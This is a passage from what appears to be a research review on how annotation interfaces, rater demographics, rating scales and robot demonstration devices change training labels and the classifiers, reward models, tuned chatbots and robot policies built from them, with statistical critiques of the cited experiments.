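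Some of these gaps could be due to chance in which workers ended up in which group. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, attributed 3 percent of the variability in similar labels to differences between workers. With that value and about 49 labels per worker, the design effect is about 2.4, and the standard error of a gap between two layouts is a little over 1 percentage point. The widest gaps, 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, are about six times the standard error and very unlikely to be chance. The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant difference in hate speech between the two versions with two screens per tweet (t = 5.93), but by this rough calculation that gap, 1.4 points, is only slightly larger than its standard error.

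Workers who saw a single screen flagged the fewest tweets in both categories, which fits the survey finding that people do not fully consider every option in a select-all list. Kern and colleagues offer several explanations. The hate speech option came first, and workers may have settled for ticking one box. Seeing both categories together may also have led them to exaggerate the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not adding a sixth layout with the options reversed.

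The researchers suspect that fatigue affected the labels in the two-pass layouts. Each category did receive fewer flags when it came second. But workers who judged hate speech in the second pass still called 31.8 percent of tweets hateful, more than workers in any layout without a second pass, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

### How much of the effect reached the models

Kern and colleagues set aside 750 tweets for testing and used the other 2,250 to train BERT, a small language model then commonly used to classify text. They trained a separate model for each combination of layout and category, repeated the training with ten random seeds and averaged the results. On test labels combined from all five layouts, the models' balanced accuracy varied by 3 points for offensive language and 2.3 points for hate speech, depending on the training layout.

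No layout was clearly best. For hate speech, the model trained on labels from the single screen was second-worst by balanced accuracy but best by ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks flagged tweets above unflagged ones.

Kern and colleagues found that models were not best at predicting labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have been if each model had learned a distinct rule from its layout. Some test sets, such as the single-screen labels for offensive language, were harder for every model. This suggests that the layouts differed more in how predictable their labels were than in the rule models learned from them.

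However, these measures could miss a change in how readily a model flags tweets. If a layout makes workers more likely to flag borderline tweets, the model trained on their labels may flag more tweets while still ranking them in the same order, and ROC-AUC would not change. The most direct evidence would be the share of tweets each model flags, which Kern and colleagues do not report.

They do report how closely the models agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To compare labels across layouts, they took the most common of each tweet's three labels under each layout. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for these labels and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the trained models' predictions.

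Higher agreement between the models than between the labels does not establish that training averages out much of the layout's effect, because ordinary noise in the labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 percent of workers would call a tweet hateful on any screen. The majority of three workers would flag it 35 percent of the time, so two groups using identical screens would reach different majorities on 46 percent of such tweets. A model pools 6,750 labels and smooths out much of this noise, so models from different layouts could agree more than the labels do even if training preserved the layout's full effect.

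To separate the two, researchers could run one layout twice with different workers and measure how much the labels and models differ. Kern and colleagues did not do this. The framework of Chew and colleagues similarly requires repeated labeling by individual workers, since momentary noise shows up only when the same person labels the same item more than once.

The results for offensive language partly make up for the missing repeat. Models from the four layouts that separated the questions agreed closely with each other, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.90, although each layout had different workers. The single-screen model agreed with them much less, at 0.68 to 0.75. A change of workers alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The single screen may have produced noisier labels, but even if so, it seems to have affected the trained model. No layout stands out in this way for hate speech.

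A model can also be damaged without losing much accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average difference in score between winning and losing answers shrank much faster. Swapping about 16 percent of pairs halved it for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping about 33 percent halved it for one with 2 billion. As the theory predicts, random errors shrank differences in reward but mostly did not change which answer scored higher.

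Labeling errors did more harm when they affected close calls. Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences reversed 40 percent of the small model's preferences, compared with 23 percent when the clearest pairs were swapped. People are probably least consistent on close calls, so real labeling errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

### Question order and fatigue

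Kern and colleagues built on an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022). In the earlier experiment, 1,007 workers labeled 20 tweets each. It tested three versions of the question, each with and without a "don't know" option. In two of the versions, the worker's answer to the first question determined whether a second one appeared.

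| Version | Answer that avoided a second question | Hate speech | Offensive only | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three categories | None | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language if "no" | "Yes" to hate speech | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech if "yes" | "No" to offensive language | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

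In both two-question versions, the answer that saved work became more common. When "yes" to hate speech ended the task for a tweet, workers labeled the most tweets as hate speech. When "no" to offensive language ended it, they flagged the fewest tweets overall. This looks like motivated misreporting, but the order of the questions changed along with the shortcut, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

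In the later experiment, Kern and colleagues always asked both questions, which removed the shortcut. The gap in hate speech labels between the two orders was 1.4 points, down from 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different tweets, so the comparison only suggests that the shortcut was the larger cause of the gap.

A "don't know" option spares workers from guessing, but it also gives them an easy way to avoid a hard decision. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that reviews this line of work, concludes that the option's value remains unclear.

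The order of the tweets may matter more than the order of the questions. In the 2022 experiment, workers called a middle group of tweets hateful 51 percent of the time when they had just seen less hateful tweets, but only 33 percent of the time when they had just seen more hateful ones. Eckman, Beck and colleagues describe this as "some evidence" of a contrast effect. The 18-point gap is far larger than any difference between layouts in the later study.

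*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) also found that the previous item influenced the next label in three older datasets, sometimes pulling ratings toward it and sometimes pushing them away. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed while working that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

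Showing items to each worker in a different random order turns most of this effect into noise. Beck recommends this but notes that it conflicts with active learning, in which the model selects the items whose labels would improve it most. If the model keeps selecting borderline posts, workers will judge each one against other borderline posts.

According to Beck's summary of a 2024 follow-up study, workers became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labeled more tweets over a session. Fatigue or learning could explain this. Hate speech has no agreed true label, so the trend does not show whether the later labels were worse or only stricter about what counts as hate. Workers in the experiment by Kern and colleagues labeled at most 50 tweets, while OpenAI's contractors would have ranked answers to hundreds of prompts each. A small effect over 50 items could grow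 or level off over a longer period.

### Checking labels suggested by AI

To save time, developers often have a model suggest a label and ask a person to check it. The risk is anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first answer they see. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied such a task with 2,784 workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, paired with statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether each statement was correct. ("Scope 3" is a category of greenhouse gas emissions.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. They also had expert labels for every table, so unlike in the hate speech studies, they could tell which answers were right.

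They randomly varied three features of the task:

- Some workers who marked a suggestion as wrong had to type in the correct value, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10 percent.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct ones. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. To keep the typing requirement from reducing rejections, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

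Early errors and the bonus had no clear effect. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of the skeptics may explain the difference.

Workers' success at catching wrong suggestions also depended on the type of error. They caught 82 percent of suggestions with mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the labeling rules to spot. If a suggesting model keeps making mistakes of the last kind, most will pass review, and the next model will train on them as approved labels.

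Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether anchoring misled them or whether they would have broken the same rules on their own. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Fort and Sagot (2010) that found more systematic errors when people started from suggested labels and more random errors when they worked without suggestions. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between workers is a poor sign of quality here, since workers who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree.

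### Experiments on rating chatbots

There is much less experimental evidence on the screens used to rate chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of these screens "more of an art than a science" because the effects of subtle changes are not well studied. Recent experiments have begun to test parts of the process.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of the question. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching a goal. The vehicle might earn more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so "which is better?" had two reasonable answers. Training participants to use one standard or the other worked well, as did showing them the relevant scores. Changing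 only the question worked for some standards in some settings. Wording can therefore affect validity by changing which idea of "better" the data measure. The result may not carry over directly to chatbots, because most chatbot ratings concern a single answer, where these two standards largely coincide.

How raters are prepared can also shift their answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who completed an extra step designed to draw on their own experience with 44 who did not. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second, and ratings of each item varied more in the first group. Part of the extra variation may come from group size, because each item had about 20 raters in the first group and 15 in the second.

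Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences between chatbot answers. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The original choices may still have reflected real preferences, since the page did not show the two answers side by side again. A real labeling tool would also have saved the original choice before any such swap. But the experiment is good evidence that a written explanation does little to confirm a rating.

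People also change their minds without being tricked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called that answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that people's choices vary a lot on their own, and an experiment on the labeling screen would have to separate the screen's effect from that variation.

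In theory, a feature that wins 55 percent of comparisons instead of 50 can become several times more common after tuning. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size between two screens, a study needs about 1,600 judgments per screen, and more if each worker supplies many of them. Most of the chatbot studies above are much smaller.

Researchers already use some of the necessary methods. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) randomized the order of the comparisons and which side each answer appeared on, while recording how people read them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) assigned each participant to one of six rating interfaces, ranging from a simple choice between two options to a flexible ranking of many, though the participants did tasks such as adjusting the colors of an image.

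The hate speech experiments show that the labeling screen can change the labels people give, and they provide good evidence that some of these differences carry over to models trained on the labels. But those models were small classifiers that learned directly from the labels. In a chatbot, preference tuning could amplify a small bias or leave it too weak to notice. Testing this would require collecting ratings on randomly assigned screens, training a separate reward model on each set of ratings, and using each reward model to tune the same chatbot.

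## Experiments that tune language models on different raters and rating formats

Researchers can test whether raters or rating formats change a language model by tuning the same model several times, each time on feedback from different people or in a different format. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varying who supplied the ratings, how fine the rating scale was and how they handled conflicting ratings. They knew who had rated every response, whereas researchers who measure opinions in released models have to guess who gave the feedback.

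### One set of responses for all raters

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. The tuning experiments used only toxicity and emotional awareness, with 5,475 ratings for each.

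All prompts concerned gender. The responses came from an "uncensored" model, without safety filtering, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. These instructions gave participants a wider range of values to judge than chatbots usually offer. The Community Alignment dataset was also meant to widen this range. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different responses, and they disagreed on 85 percent of them.

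Some of this disagreement was associated with raters' gender, politics and race. The paper says men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a woman had an even chance of rating a response above some point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man had a 45 percent chance. For emotional awareness, the chance was 56 percent for conservatives where it was even for liberals, and 59 percent for Black participants where it was even for White participants.

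The researchers then tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments they used direct preference optimization, pairing responses that participants had rated better with ones they had rated worse. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and labeled each answer as emotionally aware or not. A difference of 0.05 in emotional awareness therefore means that GPT-4o-mini labeled about 5 more answers in 100 as emotionally aware.

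To combine the results, the researchers used a random-effects meta-analysis, a method from medicine for averaging trials whose true effects may differ. If θ_i is the effect in model i, the pooled effect is

θ̂ = Σ w_i θ_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/(σ_i² + τ²)

where σ_i² is the uncertainty about the effect in model i and τ² is the estimated variance of the true effects between models. Suppose one model's effect has a standard error of 0.01 and another's has a standard error of 0.03. If τ is zero, the first model gets nine times the weight of the second. If τ is 0.03, it gets only 1.8 times the weight. A single precisely measured model therefore can't dominate the average when the models respond differently.

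### How the rater pool changed the models

For each comparison between groups, Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from each group. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's feedback (p = 0.002). Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models tuned on feedback from liberals than from conservatives (p = 0.010), and 0.046 higher for models tuned on feedback from White participants than from Black participants (p = 0.001).

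The results for emotional awareness are compatible with the higher ratings that conservative and Black participants gave, because a tendency to rate all responses higher or lower cancels out when a model learns from pairs. The groups must have differed in which responses they preferred, or in how consistently they preferred them. Consistency does not easily explain the results. The paper reports agreement within groups only for toxicity, where liberals agreed with each other slightly more than conservatives did, but Black participants agreed with each other more than White participants did.

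The AI judge may also explain part of the gap. If GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness is closer to the one liberal raters use, a model that has learned conservative preferences perfectly will still score lower. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85 percent of the time on average. Purely random errors in 15 percent of judgments would shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 0.07 would appear as 0.049. But a systematic bias toward one group's standard could create a gap, and a check of 50 responses by two people can't rule that out. A stronger test would have new raters from both groups judge both models.

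The p-values also don't account for how much the gaps would change with different participants. All seven models learned from the same participants, so the meta-analysis shows only that the gaps are not peculiar to one model. This uncertainty matters most for the smaller groups. The study had 138 Black participants, so each side of that comparison could include at most 690 ratings per dimension. Like Kern and colleagues in the hate speech experiment, the researchers don't report repeating the tuning with different raters, such as two random halves of one group, to show how much of the gap is due to chance. They also couldn't assign gender, politics or ethnicity at random, so differences in age, education or country may have contributed to the gaps.

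Ali and colleagues report that the effects stayed within the dimension that participants had rated. For example, the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. This is weak evidence that the effect of raters' gender was limited to toxicity. In a separate experiment, tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as tuning on emotional awareness itself (0.083). The toxicity gap between the women's and men's models was about 14 percent of the full effect of tuning on toxicity. If the gap in emotional awareness were also 14 percent of the 0.068 effect, it would be only 0.01, too small for this experiment to detect.

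The evidence on politics is better. Tuning on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146, and the liberal and conservative models differed in emotional awareness by more than half the full gain. If toxicity had changed in proportion, the two models would have differed in toxicity by about 0.086. The experiment would probably have detected a gap that large, but it found no significant difference.

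These gaps may be larger than they would be in an ordinary chatbot, because all seven models were versions without safety restrictions and many of the prompts came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. In theory, tuning has little effect on behaviors that a model almost never shows, so differences between raters should matter less for a chatbot that is rarely toxic.

### Feedback from different countries

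US and German participants did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions, and Ali and colleagues did not tune separate models by country. The German participants read machine translations of the English responses, so the study didn't test how they would judge answers originally written in German.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a model that does separate countries and regions. It has eleven add-on modules, each trained only on data produced by one group, such as Germans, Latin Americans, liberals or older people. This training is closer to imitation learning than to tuning on ratings. Two groups' texts can differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in values, so a difference between modules would not show how the same groups' ratings would change a model.

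In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that people within a demographic group often differ substantially, and that dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer respondents to learn from in each. A model tuned on 100 conservatives, for example, may not represent conservatives in general.

### Coarser versions of the same scale

To test the effect of the rating scale, Ali and colleagues recoded the original 5-point toxicity ratings into 3-point and binary versions and tuned the models again. The 3-point version had only "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and the binary version also dropped the neutral answers. Toxicity was lower than in the untuned models by 0.242 with the 5-point scale, 0.225 with the 3-point version and 0.198 with the binary version.

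The paper reports a p-value of about 0.014 for both the gap between the 5-point and binary versions and the gap between the 5-point and 3-point versions. One of these values may be a misprint, because the first gap is more than twice as large as the second, which the paper calls marginal. The steady decline from the 5-point to the 3-point to the binary version is still consistent with a benefit from finer scales.

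The likely reason is that recoding discards comparisons. Direct preference optimization in its basic form uses only the order of two responses, so extra points on the scale help by breaking ties. If one response gets "disagree" for toxicity and another gets "strongly disagree", the 5-point scale yields a usable pair, but the two responses tie on both coarser scales. Dropping the neutral answers removes more pairs. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding information after collection, and part of that effect may come simply from having fewer training examples.

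Every participant saw the same five options, so the effect of recoding the ratings is different from a mode effect on raters. If a form offers only two answers, a person who would have chosen "neutral" may pick one carelessly or skip the item. Someone who sees fewer options may also interpret them differently. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that recoding may not fully preserve the meaning of the ratings, and they recommend collecting ratings separately on each scale.

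### What to do when raters disagree

The treatment of conflicting ratings made the largest difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity and roughly how many labels it kept. The label counts are inferred from the paper's description of its data.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 | 1,761 |
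| Take the majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority votes and consensus filtering suppress minority views. But consensus filtering may have performed poorly simply because it left less data for tuning. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the responses, so the filter kept only about 15 percent. They state in the supplement that the method "results in fewer examples". Each training pair also needs two responses to the same prompt, and if both must pass the filter, even less data would remain. Tuning on a random sample of equal size would show how much of the poor result comes from having less data.

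The number of labels can't fully explain the results, because averaging did much better than random selection even though both leave one label per response. This may be simply because a mean of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Averaging also removes disagreement from the data, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the benefit comes much more from using every rater's judgment than from showing the model that the raters disagreed.

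The weak result for majority voting fits this explanation. With three raters and five options, all three often choose different answers. The researchers broke these ties at random, which makes a majority vote similar to picking one rater. On a binary question, three raters always produce a majority if they all answer, so voting might do relatively better there.

Averaging may still harm minorities in ways that a toxicity score doesn't capture. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures matches the overall average of 50 percent but misrepresents both groups. Researchers have to evaluate the model separately for each group to detect this error.

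How raters were assigned also adds noise. Each participant rated five randomly drawn responses, so different people usually rated the two responses in a training pair. A rater's strictness therefore affects which response appears better, whereas it would cancel out if one person rated both.

### Scores or comparisons

Developers who collect preferences usually ask which of two answers is better, though some ask for a score for each answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same answers. When they converted people's scores into comparisons, these differed from the direct comparisons for about 59 percent of 500 pairs.

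Most of these conflicts involved ties. One format produced a tie and the other a winner in 45 percent of all pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14 percent. Scores produced more ties than comparisons did, so the choice of format partly determines how many pairs a developer can use.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and human judges compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger reference model. The answers won 45.1 percent of the time with the reward model trained on comparisons and 39.2 percent with the one trained on scores, while the small model without a reward model won 33.9 percent. When the judges gave scores instead, the two reward models improved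 on the small model by similar amounts, 4.3 points for comparisons and 5.0 for scores. An evaluation can therefore favor models trained on feedback in its own format. The experiment does not show how scores and comparisons from people would affect a model, because it used no human labels in training.

An older translation experiment did train on human labels in both formats. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 people rate 800 German-to-English translations on a 5-point scale and 14 people compare the same translations in pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to tune a translation model. They measured quality with BLEU, the overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.0. Tuning raised this to 28.1 with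 the ratings and 27.8 with the comparisons.

The advantage for scores was small but stable when the researchers repeated the training. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human labels with ones computed from reference translations, scores still did better, by 28.2 to 27.8. Computed labels contain no human habits, so the gap more likely reflects the information in each format, or the way each reward model learns from it, than how people respond to the two formats. Human labels made up only about a fifth of each reward model's training examples. The rest were computed scores for other translations, which may have hidden some of the difference between the human formats.

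People were about equally reliable in both formats. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. It rose to 0.28 for scores after the researchers corrected for how strict each person was and how much of the scale they used. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. Reliability may matter more than the number of labels. An earlier project had disappointing results with 148,000 five-star ratings from users of an online shop, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that those ratings were too unreliable.

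### How strong is the preference?

A comparison can also record how much better one answer is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to score two chatbot answers separately and then choose between them, from "slightly better" to "much better". Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score, the best model trained on scores reached 93.0 percent and the best one trained on comparisons reached 92.7 percent. A reward model trained on the comparisons without their strength reached 91.5 percent.

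The two formats were much more consistent in Wang and colleagues' data than in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The difference between two answers' scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But annotators scored the answers just before comparing them, so they may have adjusted one judgment to fit the other. Wang and colleagues also averaged across several annotators and discarded pairs with wide disagreement. Even so, when two answers had equal scores, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

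The benefit of recording how strongly raters preferred an answer mostly disappeared in the finished chatbots. The researchers used direct preference optimization to tune a 70-billion-parameter model three times, once with only which answer raters preferred and twice with the strength of the preference as well. The three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts. The margin of error was almost 3 points.

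Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the strength of a preference matters because tuning involves trade-offs between prompts. A dataset of simple choices counts correcting dangerous medical advice and fixing a spelling mistake as one win each. Suppose two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt, but one cares mainly about the medical question and the other about spelling. Their choices would be identical, so no training method could determine from them which model each developer wants. This limit comes from asking only which answer is better, so it remains even if raters never make a mistake.

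To measure strength, they asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. They then tuned the same model on the choices alone or on the amounts. Both versions favored the preferred answer about equally often on new examples, at 51.1 and 51.6 percent. But they succeeded on different examples:

| Measure | Choices only | Amounts people would pay |
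|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that a feedback format can change what a model prioritizes, beyond making it better or worse overall. The evidence is tentative because an AI model classified the differences as style or substance, the paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and participants did not actually have to pay. The paper's other test is more reassuring. In 401 cases, labelers said which of two simplified models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the model the labeler preferred 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone.

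### Do raters or formats matter more?

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the makeup of the rater pool. Their summary gives the pool effects in percentage points, such as 5.0 for politics, and the format effects as relative changes, such as 22 percent for 5-point over binary ratings. These numbers are not comparable, so the table below puts them on the same scale. The last column shows each gap divided by the full effect of tuning on everyone's 5-point ratings for the same dimension (0.242 for toxicity and 0.083 for emotional awareness).

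| Choice | Dimension | Gap between models | Gap relative to the full tuning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 | 14% |
| 5-point or 3-point ratings | Toxicity | 0.017 | 7% |
| 5-point or binary ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 | 18% |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 | 35% |
| All ratings or unanimous responses only | Toxicity | 0.203 | 84% |
| Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 59% |
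| White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 55% |

The raters' gender affected toxicity about as much as the number of points on the rating scale did, and how disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect than either. The political and ethnic gaps are similar in absolute size to the gap between 5-point and binary ratings, but they are large compared with the modest gain in emotional awareness from tuning. The percentages are only a rough guide because the group comparisons used smaller training sets than the full experiment.

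The comparison also favors the technical choices because the researchers gave both groups in each pool comparison the same number of ratings, while the coarser scales and the consensus filter reduced the amount of usable data. Part of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from sample size. The choice of training method, made entirely after collection, also mattered. When the researchers tuned models on both dimensions at once, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, while a rival method lowered it by only 0.020 with the same feedback.

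Ali and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Every model in the group comparisons used the 5-point scale with all ratings kept, so the results don't show whether a coarser scale would widen or hide the gap between liberal and conservative raters. Testing this would take at least four versions of each model, with liberal and conservative participants randomly assigned to a 5-point or a binary scale.

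## Experiments on control devices and demonstrators in imitation learning

When a robot learns by imitation, the control device takes the place of the rating form and the demonstrator that of the rater. Researchers can vary either one, train a separate policy on each set of recordings and compare the results. A policy is a model that chooses the robot's next movement from its camera and sensor readings. Success can be easy to check, as when the task is to open a drawer, so these studies avoid many disputes about what counts as a good answer. But physical trials are slow, so researchers often test a policy only a few dozen times.

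### Three ways to steer a robot arm

In hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, the robot's motors only support the weight of its arm. The person controls every joint and can feel when the arm reaches the end of its range or touches something. But the work is tiring, and the robot has to replay each movement afterwards.

Most existing robot datasets were collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, using a VR controller or a spacemouse. With a VR controller, the robot's gripper copies the movements of the demonstrator's hand. This makes reaching natural, but a wrist can turn only so far, so for a large rotation the demonstrator has to release a button, turn the hand back and start again. A spacemouse is a small knob that a person pushes, tilts and twists to set the gripper's direction and speed. It makes moving in a straight line easy, but many people find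 rotations confusing.

### One demonstrator, three devices

Li and colleagues, whose formula for device distortion appeared in the theory section, compared all three devices on a single robot arm. The tasks were opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump of a hand sanitizer bottle. One demonstrator, who was new to the devices and practiced equally with each, recorded 100 trajectories per device and task, or 900 in total. To keep conditions similar, the demonstrator switched devices after every 10 trajectories and marked the starting positions.

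The researchers then trained a diffusion policy on each set. This type of policy refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements. Each policy had 20 test trials, half of them in situations outside the range of the training data.

The best device depended on the task. Hand-guiding produced the best policies for the drawer and the glass, with a large margin on the drawer, but not for the sanitizer, where the researchers' correction for the missing force made the recorded commands jerky.

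In a separate user study, 12 students, half of them experienced in training robots, tried all three devices. They needed less practice with hand-guiding (p = 0.038) and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically tiring. Most preferred it for controlling the arm, but most would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

Li and colleagues therefore tried combining a small amount of hand-guided data with more VR data. On the drawer and glass tasks, the best policies trained on mixed data did about 20 percent better on average than those trained on data from one device. This figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of mixing, because it is based on the best-performing mixtures.

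### How much 20 trials can show

On the glass task, a policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 75 percent of trials, compared with 70 percent for 100 hand-guided ones. That is 15 successes out of 20 against 14. A standard 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for a success rate p in n trials is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 successes out of 20, this gives a range of 53 to 89 percent, and for 14 out of 20, a range of 48 to 85 percent. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the ranking on this task could easily reverse in another 20 trials. A simple significance test could distinguish a policy with 15 successes from a weaker one only if the weaker one succeeded 8 times or fewer. Reliably detecting a true difference between 75 and 70 percent would take about 1,250 trials per policy.

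The large margin on the drawer is more believable, but even there the interval covers only chance variation in the test trials. It leaves out variation from retraining the policy or using a different demonstrator. With only one demonstrator, the experiment can't separate a device's effect from that person's skill with it.

### Consistent actions and varied situations

To explain why some data work better, Li and colleagues used two measures from Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*. Action variance measures how much the recorded actions differ in similar situations:

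action variance = (1/N) Σ (a − ā)²

Here a is a recorded action, ā is the average action at the K most similar arm positions in the dataset, and N is the number of recorded moments. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle by moving 2 cm to the left and half 2 cm to the right. The action variance is 4 cm² and the average action is zero, so a simple policy that learns the average will drive straight into the obstacle. If every demonstration moved 2 cm to the left, the variance would be zero. State diversity measures how spread out the recorded situations are.

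Inconsistent actions matter because errors build up. A slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next movement is likely to be worse. Belkhale and colleagues proved a limit on how far the policy's situations can drift from the demonstrator's:

drift ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) d_t

where H is the number of steps in the task and d_t is the average gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's choice of action at step t, in the situations the policy actually reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a gap at the very start has a weight of 100, while the same gap after 90 steps has a weight of only 10.

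Variety in demonstrations can help a policy recover from errors, but the benefit depends on where the variety comes from. In simulations, Belkhale and colleagues either disturbed the robot's movements from outside or added random errors to the demonstrator's commands, and compared amounts of noise that put the robot in a similar range of situations. Outside disturbances usually improved the policy up to a point, because the recorded commands still showed the right reaction. Errors in the commands did more harm, especially when there were few demonstrations.

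In the data from Li and colleagues, hand-guiding had the lowest action variance on the drawer and glass tasks but high variance on the sanitizer task, which matches how well the policies performed. Teleoperation covered more varied situations. Three tasks are too few to establish that the measures predict success. The calculation also compares only arm positions, so it treats two moments as similar even if the glass is in a different place and requires a different action.

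### Slow and fast tasks

A demonstrator can stop and adjust while opening a drawer, but not while flipping an object in a pan or pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle. *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) compared the VR controller and the spacemouse on these two dynamic tasks and two static ones. Each of the 25 participants had up to five attempts at each task, stopping after the first success.

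| Task | Successful attempts, VR controller | Successful attempts, spacemouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
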